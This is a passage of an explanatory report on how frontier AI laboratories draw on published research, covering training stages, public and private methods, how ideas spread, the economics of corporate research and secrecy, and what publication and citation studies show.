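# Public and private ideas in frontier AI: how far the leading laboratories read and build on published research

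## What the question means and how AI models are built

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some of the methods in their models come from published research, while others are ones the companies developed themselves and never described in public. The balance between the two affects how fast a rival can catch up with the leader and how likely an outside safety researcher's finding is to reach the systems it concerns. No outsider has a full list of what goes into a frontier model, so the evidence is indirect, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

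The question "Do the laboratories build on published research?" can be about reading, use, or contribution. Reading is whether their staff follow the open literature, which is everything technical that anyone can read, from papers and preprints to code and blog posts. Use is whether methods from that literature end up in the models. Contribution is how much of the improvement in models those methods account for. A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. A researcher may read fifty papers a month and find that none of the ideas work when tested. A company may use a public method that nobody on its staff has read about, because it came with a software library. A model may use many public methods that every competitor has too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, mentions in passing that the big laboratories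 still follow the academic literature. That claim is about reading, and the essay gives no figure for how often the reading leads to anything.

### Where an idea can enter a model

In a 2026 post for OpenAI, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described how a frontier model is built. A company builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge body of text, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions. Everything after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is more training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and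 training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pachocki added that new methods can blur the line between the phases.

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pretraining a model on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 Nvidia chips, followed by a shorter "mid-training" phase of 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, mathematics and code. The team then used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model.

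New ideas can concern the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the choice and cleaning of data, the training procedure, or the hardware and the software that runs on it. Even in a report as open as Microsoft AI's, the company discloses more about some of these than others. It cites earlier public work for most parts of the architecture, and it explains at length how it filters web pages and removes duplicates. But it withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

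Laboratories test an idea they have read about before using it. Microsoft AI, for example, trained a series of baseline models of increasing size and fitted the curve L = AC^(−α) + E to their results. L is the error in predicting held-out text, C is the computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants from the fit. When a modified model reached error L′ using computation C′, the team used the curve to estimate how much computation the baseline would have needed to reach L′, and divided that by C′. A result of 1.3 means that the baseline would have needed 30% more computation than the modified model. The team repeated the comparison at several sizes because the apparent benefit of a new method often shrinks as computation grows.

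The answer can also change with the hardware. One of these tests concerned "mixture of experts" layers, which contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's own design alternates such layers with ordinary ones, while the more common design uses them throughout. A version of the common design with one expert that is always active scored 1.03 against Microsoft's when the team counted arithmetic operations, but 0.82 when it counted training time on its own machines. A laboratory could therefore be right to drop the common design after trying it, even if the paper that favoured it was sound.

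Laboratories seem to keep much of their post-training secret. In a December 2024 conversation that Lee published as *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, the co-host Dean Ball called post-training "kind of secretive", with many details unknown outside the companies. Laboratories also keep some pretraining information secret. Pachocki's post gave OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, but laboratories usually treat such numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

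Those figures also suggest that the stage where progress happens can shift. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He also concluded that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. His reading is open to doubt because scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens and OpenAI's test data is small. But if he is roughly right, a study of pretraining alone would miss most of what changed at OpenAI in those years, because the changes came in post-training, the stage outsiders know least about.

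### Public ideas, private ideas and know-how

A public idea is a method that the open literature describes well enough for a competent team to try it. A private idea is one that only one or a few companies know and that nobody has published in that much detail. Some ideas fall between the two. The method behind AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was in this position for some months. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew the broad design but lacked the exact architecture, the training tricks and the loss function (the quantity that training drives down). A small academic team used what was known to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

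Know-how is the practical skill of making a method work at scale, and a written description only partly conveys it. For example, Microsoft AI compared ways of spreading tokens evenly over the experts in its network and found that the best method could depend on how many tokens each expert had room for, even when very few tokens were dropped. All the methods were public, but Microsoft AI had to run experiments to learn which result to trust for a given set-up, and a competitor with a different set-up would have to run its own.

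Published research is also broader than academic research, the part of the open literature written mainly by people at universities or public institutes. For example, researchers at Google described the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer's core is a mechanism called attention, which the network uses to weigh the other tokens in a passage as it processes each one. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series (the T stands for "transformer").

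An idea is public if outsiders have access to it, wherever it originated. When OpenAI adopted the transformer, it used a public idea that came from a competitor, so the transformer is not evidence that AI companies depend on universities or that they need nothing from outside. A company's idea is private until the company publishes it, and Google and OpenAI now publish far less about their leading models. Epoch AI lists modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation) and reasoning models among the most notable innovations, and attributes all of them to OpenAI and Google. If that list is fair, even a finding that frontier models rest mostly on public ideas would reveal little about how much they owe to universities.

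### What "share of progress" can mean

Shares are usually measured in computation saved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one method twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the computation. Algorithmic progress is improvement of this kind. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, relative to some reference date or developer. If methods become four times as efficient, a company that uses the same computation as before has four times the effective compute.

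Ho and colleagues build this into a scaling law. They replace the number of parameters N with an effective number, N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year and α′ the rate of progress. They adjust the amount of data D in the same way, with a separate rate. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so effective compute grows with both effective quantities. The formula treats progress as a smooth trend, with no term for who invented a method or whether anyone published it, and it covers only pretraining.

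With that unit, "the share of progress due to public ideas" still has at least three meanings:

- the share of the methods in use that are public;
- the share of the efficiency gained since some earlier date that public methods account for;
- the share of one company's lead over its rivals that public methods account for.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Company A's new model uses twenty methods, eighteen of them public. It needs 24 times less computation than a model from three years earlier to reach the same performance. The public methods together cut computation by a factor of 8, and the two private ones by a factor of 3. Company B has no private methods and uses seventeen of the eighteen public ones. Its engineers could not get the other one to work, and it would have cut computation by a further factor of 1.2.

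By a count of methods, A's model is 90% public. Efficiency gains multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit for them is by logarithms. The public methods' factor of 8 then accounts for about 65% of the total factor of 24 (log 8 / log 24). A leads B by a factor of 3.6, which is the private factor of 3 times the factor of 1.2 that B failed to get from public methods. On the same scale, the public share of the lead is about 14%, and even that part is due to A's know-how. If B's engineers fixed their problem next month, that share would drop to zero without any change to A's model.

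Real data also show that some methods contribute far more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule, which trains a smaller model on more data with the same amount of computation. The 88% involves extrapolation, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Both ideas were published by companies, the transformer by Google and the Chinchilla rule by DeepMind, which was then Google's sister company. Many other methods were published in those years, but most would add very little to the total gain.

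Counting methods has another weakness, which is that nobody can say where one method ends and the next begins. The efficiency share is also imperfect, because the saving from a method can depend on the model's scale. The two changes behind the 88% save more as computation grows, while many of the changes that laboratories test save less. The public and private shares can therefore differ between a small model and a large one that use identical methods.

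For the lead over rivals, the closest thing to a measurement comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They explain a model's benchmark score, on a log-odds scale, as a sum:

score = constant + β·log₁₀(computation) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect represents shared progress, meaning efficiency gains that appear across developers over time. The company effect is one developer's advantage over others at the same date and with the same computation. Both can be converted into effective compute. In the main estimate, β is 0.79, so ten times the computation adds 0.79 to the score. A company effect of 0.79 therefore raises the score as much as ten times the computation would.

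The split between shared progress and the company effect does not match the split between public and private ideas. An unpublished technique that five laboratories picked up through hiring would count as shared progress, and a public method that one company uses unusually well would count towards its company effect. Mertens and colleagues say that a company effect may also include high-quality datasets and engineering excellence.

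All three shares also leave out computation. Ho and colleagues found that growth in computation contributed more to performance between 2012 and 2023 than better methods did, so a source that supplies a large share of the ideas may account for only a modest share of the progress.

### How ideas move

Diffusion is the spread of an idea, or of a product such as a trained model, from those who have it to others. Ben Cottier argues in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that diffusion also helps the leading company. Research covers too many areas for one organisation to be first to every insight, so the leader gains when others share theirs.

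Papers and technical reports are the most visible channel for sharing ideas, and code often includes details that a paper leaves out. A company can also release an open-weight model, usually with a description of its design. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, so rivals can examine it directly.

Researchers can also carry ideas between laboratories. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers keep moving between the leading laboratories, and likens the frontier to one tightly connected ecosystem. It is harder to show that ideas move with them, and the best test comes from universities. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) measured how often computer science departments took up each of five research topics by hiring someone who already worked on it. For all five, this happened more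 often than in a randomised baseline. The pattern was clearest for topic modelling and incremental computing. Deep learning became so popular that many departments took it up without such a hire. Confidentiality agreements should weaken the effect among company researchers, but these researchers also know things that no paper contains, so they have more to bring to a new employer.

Ideas also spread through leaks and gossip. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that company researchers occasionally volunteer what look like leaks of important proprietary information. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the series that includes Cottier's piece, also lists theft as a route.

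Distillation, in the strict sense, means training a smaller model on the full set of probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible output, as Epoch AI explains. Most people now use the word more loosely, for training one model on the text that another produces, which requires only ordinary access to the teacher. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation transfers some of the teacher's ability but not the method behind it, and Epoch AI expects that companies that distil will still have to build their own reinforcement learning to get broad reasoning skills.

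Finally, two groups can arrive at the same idea independently. Cottier calls this multiple discovery and notes that both groups probably drew in part on the same earlier work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, found simultaneous discoveries to be about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. It explains that AI researchers post preprints so quickly that what would have been a parallel discovery becomes a follow-up citing the original. This applies only to ideas that someone posts. If two companies find the same technique and keep it secret, conference papers won't show it, and without preprints to alert them, the companies may well duplicate each other's work.

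## Why companies read, publish and withhold research

Economists studied company research, mostly in manufacturing, long before frontier AI laboratories existed. Much of their work is about why companies pay for their own scientists when anyone can read published research for almost nothing, and why they often let those scientists publish discoveries where competitors will see them.

### Why reading requires research

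*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave the standard answer to the first puzzle. It defines absorptive capacity as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. The argument starts from the psychology of individuals. In one experiment the paper cites, students who already knew Pascal learned a second programming language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they understood the underlying concepts better.

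The same goes for companies, in their view. Research and development (R&D) produces new knowledge and also keeps a company able to use what competitors and universities produce. A company that does no research will get little out of even a rich public literature.

How much research a company needs to do depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal expect more difficulty when the knowledge is complex, each finding builds on earlier ones, the field moves fast, and much of the knowledge isn't written down. They also expect university research to be harder to use than knowledge from an equipment supplier, because universities don't aim their work at one company's needs. Most of this describes AI well, and Microsoft AI's tests of its expert layers are a small example. The theory therefore predicts that a frontier laboratory needs a large research staff just to keep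 up, and that a smaller company will learn less from the same papers.

Some companies rely on "gatekeepers", a few people who follow outside work and translate it for their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal think this works badly when technology changes quickly and nobody can predict which team will need a given finding. In those conditions, they argue, it is better to have many people in contact with outside work. They also warn that a group with its own specialised language can become so inward-looking that it stops taking in outside ideas, which managers call the "not invented here" syndrome. A laboratory with many secret methods might be prone to this, since its staff would have less and less in common with the people who write the public papers. That is conjecture, and fierce competition might equally keep the laboratory's staff reading.

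The argument for the theory is more persuasive than the measured evidence. Cohen and Levinthal tested whether companies' R&D spending responded to the amount of outside knowledge and the difficulty of learning it. They used spending data from 1,719 business units of 318 American companies between 1975 and 1977, and a survey of R&D managers about which outside knowledge mattered in their industry. Such a test can show that companies spend as if learning mattered to them, but not how much they learned.

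*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, points out that American companies took up research when American universities were behind the world frontier. The companies were making up for what universities couldn't give them, so a large research department does not prove that a company depends on outside science. AI laboratories may be in a similar position today, because few universities have the computing power to train a large model.

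### What a company loses when rivals use its research

Economists call it a spillover when knowledge that one company paid for benefits another. The traditional view is that spillovers discourage research because competitors share the gains. Cohen and Levinthal added that spillovers also encourage research, because the more knowledge spills over from competitors, the more a company gains from having researchers who can use it. They expect this second effect to be stronger when learning is hard and when a rival's advances do little damage to the company's own profits.

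Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, modelled the damage directly. Two companies compete, and only one of them, company 0, does research. It chooses an amount of research r₀, both companies then choose how much to innovate (d₀ and d₁), and finally they compete in the market. Company 0's payoff is

v₀ = Π₀(d₀, d₁) − φ(r₀; λ)·d₀ − γ·r₀

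Π₀ is its profit in the product market, φ is its cost per unit of innovation, and γ is the cost of a unit of research. Research lowers φ, and it does so more effectively the better the company is at using its own findings, which λ measures. But the research also lowers the rival's cost of innovation, by an amount that depends on the rival's ability to learn from it, θ. Company 0 does best by adding research until

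(∂Π₀/∂d₁)·(∂d₁/∂r₀) − d₀·(∂φ/∂r₀) − γ = 0

The first term is the profit that company 0 loses because its research helps the rival to innovate. The middle term is the saving on its own innovation, which is positive because φ falls as research grows. In the simplest case, a higher λ leads to more research and a higher θ to less. If each company adjusts its innovation in response to the other's, the effect on the amount of research could be positive or negative, and only data can show which.

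Arora and colleagues studied 800,000 scientific papers published by American listed companies between 1980 and 2015, and the patents that cite them. Their main sample has 3,807 manufacturing companies. They count a citation as internal use if the patent belongs to the company that published the paper, and as a spillover to a rival if it belongs to another company, with more weight if the two companies sell similar products.

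Companies went on to publish more if their own patents cited their papers, and less if rivals cited them. Stock-market value followed the same pattern. The main estimate is that about 0.63 internal citations offset the value lost to one rival citation, so an internal citation added roughly one and a half times as much value as a rival citation removed. The corresponding figure for the number of papers is 0.64.

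These ratios are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. A promising research topic draws citations from everyone and raises the value of every company working on it, which can hide the harm from spillovers. To address this, Arora and colleagues used differences between states in R&D tax credits, which change how much rivals patent without making the topic more promising. The estimated effect of rival citations on market value then went from −0.036 to −0.407, with a standard error of 0.201. Because the estimate changed so much and is imprecise, the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. The researchers do not claim that their estimates are causal.

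Discoveries at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center frequently ended up benefiting Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. But Xerox also got the laser printer, and Arora and colleagues say that inventions close to its core business paid back the investment, at least for a time. Across American industry, the benefits of corporate research seem to have shifted towards rivals. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents in 1990 cited research by their own company and by rivals about equally often, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's. In the published version of their paper, Arora and colleagues conclude that companies will probably cut research's share of R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science.

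AI laboratories fit this model imperfectly. The sample stops in 2015 and covers only listed manufacturers, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could be in it. More importantly, the model assumes that doing research produces spillovers, and the data use published papers to measure research. But a laboratory can do a great deal of research without publishing it. In the model's terms, it can choose to lower θ. A fall in publications from AI laboratories is therefore not evidence that they do less research, although it would be counted as a fall in research at a manufacturer in this dataset.

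### A baseline from manufacturing

The best-known evidence on how much public research companies use comes from a survey that Carnegie Mellon University ran in 1994. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh used it in *Links and Impacts* (2002) to study how university and government research affects industrial R&D. The survey asked managers of company R&D units about their work over the previous three years. Nearly 1,500 companies responded, according to *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002), a release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

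Walsh (2001) reported in a talk, *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, that 29% of the surveyed units' projects had used research findings from universities or government laboratories, 22% had used instruments and techniques from them, and 8% had used prototypes. Public research was rarely the main source of new projects. INFORMS reports that 90% of respondents named customers as a source of project ideas and 74% their own manufacturing operations. But public research contributed about as much to completing projects as to suggesting them, so a survey that asked only about the source of ideas would have missed about half of its role.

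Managers ranked publications as the most important channel, followed by informal contact with academics, then conferences and consulting, with hiring further down. Patents and licences ranked at the bottom except in the drug industry, where they were key. The results also partly fit the theory of absorptive capacity, since Cohen and colleagues found that public research had a disproportionate influence on larger companies. But they found the same for start-ups, which the theory does not obviously predict.

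The 29% is an imperfect baseline for AI. It covers only research from universities and government laboratories, so it would exclude Google's transformer paper and anything else one company learned from another's publications. An AI laboratory that used academic findings in 29% of its projects would be an ordinary industrial user of academic research by 1990s standards, and its use of the whole open literature would be higher. The figure also gives the same weight to a project that borrowed a minor technique and one that depended entirely on a public discovery. Walsh acknowledged that the survey measures the flow of research but not the stock. For example, an engineer who relies every day on mathematics learned at university may well not report that as using public research.

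The survey also provides a check on patent citations, the measure Arora and colleagues rely on. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) matched the managers' answers to the patents of 676 laboratories. Citations reflected knowledge from publications reasonably well, but missed knowledge from consulting and joint projects, as well as knowledge companies used in their own basic research. Roach and Cohen warn that citation counts can substantially underestimate how much public research helps companies innovate. The problem is probably worse in AI, where a laboratory can adopt a published method without filing a patent or writing a paper.

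### How AI laboratories became more secretive

In the 2010s, the AI laboratories of large technology companies imitated academic settings, took a growing part in scientific conferences and published their findings as papers, according to research reviewed in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025). Google's release of the transformer design in 2017 was normal at the time. As late as 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, number of layers and mix of training text.

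OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, broke clearly with earlier publishing practice. It gave test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computation used, and how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from conversations with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

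By 2026 secrecy seems to have become common among the leading laboratories. According to an Axios report summarised by the Turkish news outlet Anews, that year's AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of AI, found that the most advanced models were now the least transparent and that their developers disclosed little about how they were trained.

This history roughly matches what the model of Arora and colleagues predicts. When Google published the transformer, OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, so its use of the idea did Google little commercial harm at first. Six years later the two companies were offering rival chatbots. The money at stake has grown since then. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose from $1 billion in late 2024 to $9 billion a year later, according to Anews. As the leading companies stood to lose more from rivals' gains, they published less.

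But the timing alone can't show that competition made companies more secretive. Models also became more capable in these years, so a company sincerely worried about misuse would have become more secretive at about the same time. The choice of what to withhold is better evidence of motive. A laboratory that mainly wants to protect its products would restrict only papers close to those products, and the reported focus on "strategic" generative AI papers at Google DeepMind fits that. Microsoft AI's choice to describe its architecture but not its full list of datasets fits too.

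The six-month delay also makes economic sense. Cohen and Levinthal don't count a competitor's knowledge as a spillover if it gets out after the competitor has exploited its head start, because it is no longer valuable by then. If a method loses most of its commercial value within half a year, a company would lose little by publishing it after that and would still get the credit. Outsiders who rely on the papers would still learn about the methods, but only once they were somewhat out of date.

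### Why patents are little help

In principle, a company could patent a method and then publish it. Drug companies do something like this, and INFORMS notes that patents protect inventions better in drugs than in any other manufacturing industry. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI research, says the laboratories are secretive partly because patents protect AI methods poorly.

A patent protects a training method less well than it protects a drug. A rival that copies a patented drug sells it openly, and a chemist can analyse it. A training method leaves few visible traces in the finished model, and a competitor uses it inside its own data centre, so the patent holder might never find out. Even if it did, a small change to the method might be enough to avoid the patent. The application also has to describe the invention, which gives competitors the information that the company wanted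 to protect.

Weak patent protection explains why companies choose secrecy over patents, but not why they became more secretive when they did. AI methods were presumably no easier to patent in 2017, when Google published the transformer. Weak protection became a reason for secrecy only once the companies had something valuable to lose.

### Why laboratories still publish

Recruitment is one likely reason the leading laboratories still publish research that rivals can use. Researchers build careers on papers, and employers that forbid publishing make it harder for them to show others their work. Houssard cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that about 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight to companies. Laboratories competing for these people have a reason to offer some of what a university would. Publishing also keeps laboratories in contact with academics, which some of the research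 Houssard reviews describes as a deliberate way of staying close to new knowledge.

Companies also publish for the sake of their reputation, since research can impress investors, customers and regulators. Arora and colleagues reasoned that if this were the main motive, a citation from a rival would be good publicity and should go along with a higher market value. They found that it went along with a lower one, so in their sample the harm from spillovers outweighed any benefit to reputation on average. A young AI company that needs to raise billions of dollars may well value its reputation more than the average manufacturer does, but the finding is still a reason not to rely too much on this explanation.

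A company can also publish to set a standard. If outside researchers adopt its design, their improvements will work with its systems, and new recruits will already know how to use them. There is little direct evidence for this motive, but the papers Houssard reviews show that such influence is possible. Papers with company authors are among the most cited in AI, and several studies find that research involving companies concentrates on a narrower range of tasks and methods. Companies may be steering the field by publishing, or everyone may just be working on the methods that currently give the best results.

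## What publication and citation counts show

Several teams have counted the papers that AI companies publish and the citations those papers receive. The counts show that other researchers cite a few companies' work very heavily. They show much less about how the companies use other people's research, mainly because most of the counts cover only citations to the companies' papers and leave out the work those papers cite.

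### Companies and universities compared

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six American universities prominent in AI. Its dataset has 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, where the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". The team added papers and research blog posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic.

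AI papers often have dozens of authors at several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of the citations. The main results, counted this way, were:

| | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
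| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| **All six universities** | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the companies received about 50% more citations. Google DeepMind accounts for well over half of the company total on both measures, so the company figures mostly reflect Google's research. OpenAI and Anthropic published very little given their importance, but their papers received far more citations on average than the universities' papers. Differences in subject don't seem to explain the citation gap. When Strauss and colleagues controlled for whether a paper was about safety, and for which safety topic, company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

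The totals for individual companies are uncertain. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, so including it would raise OpenAI's citation total by more than 70%. Meta's figures are probably too low because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website. Another table in the study gives lower totals, 3,140 university papers and 1,272 company papers, but the ratio is similar.

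Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, as the Financial Times reported, and that it has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no commercial chatbots to protect by withholding papers. University research on language models is unlikely to have shrunk in 2024, so part of the fall may come from the data, for example if OpenAlex was slow to add recent papers. Only the amount by which Google DeepMind's output fell more than the universities' is evidence of secrecy, and the study shows this in a chart without giving figures.

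The two groups wrote surprisingly few papers together, although researchers often move from one to the other. Collaboration with companies in general has grown over the longer run, and MIT Sloan reports that the number of papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000. In the same article Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind the "secret sauce" study, contrasts AI with drug research, where universities can identify targets for new drugs and companies can run the clinical trials. He argues that AI work is harder to divide this way because a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model. If so, university researchers without access to such a model will find it hard to contribute. This may apply less to individual training methods, since Microsoft AI tested many of those one at a time, although it needed its own models and computers to do so.

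### Startups that rarely publish

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a July 2026 preprint by a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford, covers 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. The team counted papers from 1998 to 2025 in which a company had a leading role. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had none. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, or about 0.1%.

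Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI had 39.4% of the citations, followed by the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6% and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, with 6.9%.

Even at OpenAI, only eight researchers, out of about 4,500 staff, had written five or more papers. This is weak evidence of how many others read papers, since an engineer can follow the literature closely without publishing. One figure in the preprint suggests contact with academia: 38% of the 1,988 company authors also held a post at a university or research institute.

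The team also compared companies' valuations with how much they published and found almost no correlation (0.017). This counts against the idea that startups need papers to impress investors, at least across the whole group.

The 52.4% may include companies that do research, because the count misses research that companies circulate only internally or publish without disclosing the affiliation, according to Herald Business. It covers research papers, so it presumably also leaves out blog posts and technical reports that appear only on company websites. Most of the 317 companies are not frontier laboratories, and the sample excludes Google DeepMind because it is part of a much larger company.

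Anthropic's citation count depends heavily on where researchers look for its papers. Strauss and colleagues found none in OpenAlex and got them from elsewhere, mainly the company's website. With those papers included, Anthropic had nearly half as many citations as OpenAI. It is not among the three most-cited companies that Herald Business lists from the preprint. The two studies cover different years and assign credit differently, which could explain some of the difference, but a count limited to conventional papers would miss much of what Anthropic publishes.

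### Who cites whom

When a university researcher cites an OpenAI paper, the researcher has probably used an idea from OpenAI. The citation is not evidence that OpenAI has used ideas from the university. A laboratory whose staff never read outside papers could have the same citation count as one whose staff read widely.

Citations also don't show who had the original idea. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies then refine, although their examples include the transformer, which came from Google. The refinement may well attract more citations than the original, especially if it comes with useful software. The paper describing PyTorch, Meta's widely used machine-learning library, raises the citation counts of company research, but researchers cite it because they use the tool, whatever they think of Meta's ideas.

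The references in companies' own papers are a better guide to what they take from others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) comes closest to examining these. The researchers analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with most comparisons covering 2018 to 2022, and sorted them by the funders named in the acknowledgements. About 10% had industry funding, 51% had only public or non-profit funding, and the rest named no funder.

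Their measure of insularity compares where each group's citations go:

insularity score = (share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to industry-funded papers) − (average of that share across all three funding groups)

Gnewuch and Ruas found a score of 2 percentage points for industry-funded papers. To use invented figures, the score would be 2 points if 17% of the citations in these papers went to other industry-funded papers and the average for the three groups was 15%. Papers with public funding and papers with no funding both favoured their own group by more than 2 points. The paper's full title nevertheless claims "Greater Insularity" for research funded by big technology companies.

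Comparing the groups' scores is not entirely fair because industry-funded papers are a small group, so a 2-point difference is proportionally larger for them than for publicly funded papers. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that company-funded researchers ignore everyone else's work.

Gnewuch and Ruas also measured the average age of cited work by subtracting each cited paper's publication year from that of the paper citing it. The average was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 for those with public or non-profit funding, and 5.03 for those with no funding, a difference of about three months at most. Industry-funded papers also cited the most work from their own year of publication, so their authors seem to follow new research at least as closely as other researchers do. However, this evidence about reading comes from people who write conference papers, and they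 have to discuss recent work to get past reviewers.

Relying on acknowledgements also creates a more basic problem. A Google employee who writes a paper as part of the job may have no funder to thank, so the paper would count as unfunded, while a paper by a professor with a Google grant would count as industry-funded. The "industry" group may therefore include many university researchers and leave out many of the laboratories' own. The sample also omits NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, because the database did not include it, and the data end in 2022, before the leading companies became much more secretive.

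Industry-funded papers received a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with none. But funding poorly predicts how often any one paper will be cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation in citations. The usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

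### What the published papers leave out

Even a complete record of the references in laboratories' papers would cover only the work the companies chose to release. Semafor reported in February 2024 that technology companies had spent the previous decade recruiting academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT came out, the top AI companies began asking staff to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

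Gnewuch and Ruas found that the industry-funded share of conference papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies are moving to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing, as OpenAI did when it released its GPT-4 report on its own website. A count of conference papers would make that move look like a decline in research.

If companies mainly hold back papers on methods that give them an advantage, their published papers will be a poor guide to how they build their best models. It is hard to say whether this makes them look more or less reliant on public research than they are, because a secret training method might be a small change to a university idea or might depend on years of unpublished internal experiments. References probably overstate the public share, though, because authors can easily cite a public paper but will rarely cite a confidential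 memo. A paper that drew on ten internal results and two conference papers could have an entirely public bibliography.

### Academic tests of outdated models

Counts can also measure what universities offer the laboratories. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied papers that test language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model to sort the 112,303 results, of which 18,574 met their criteria.

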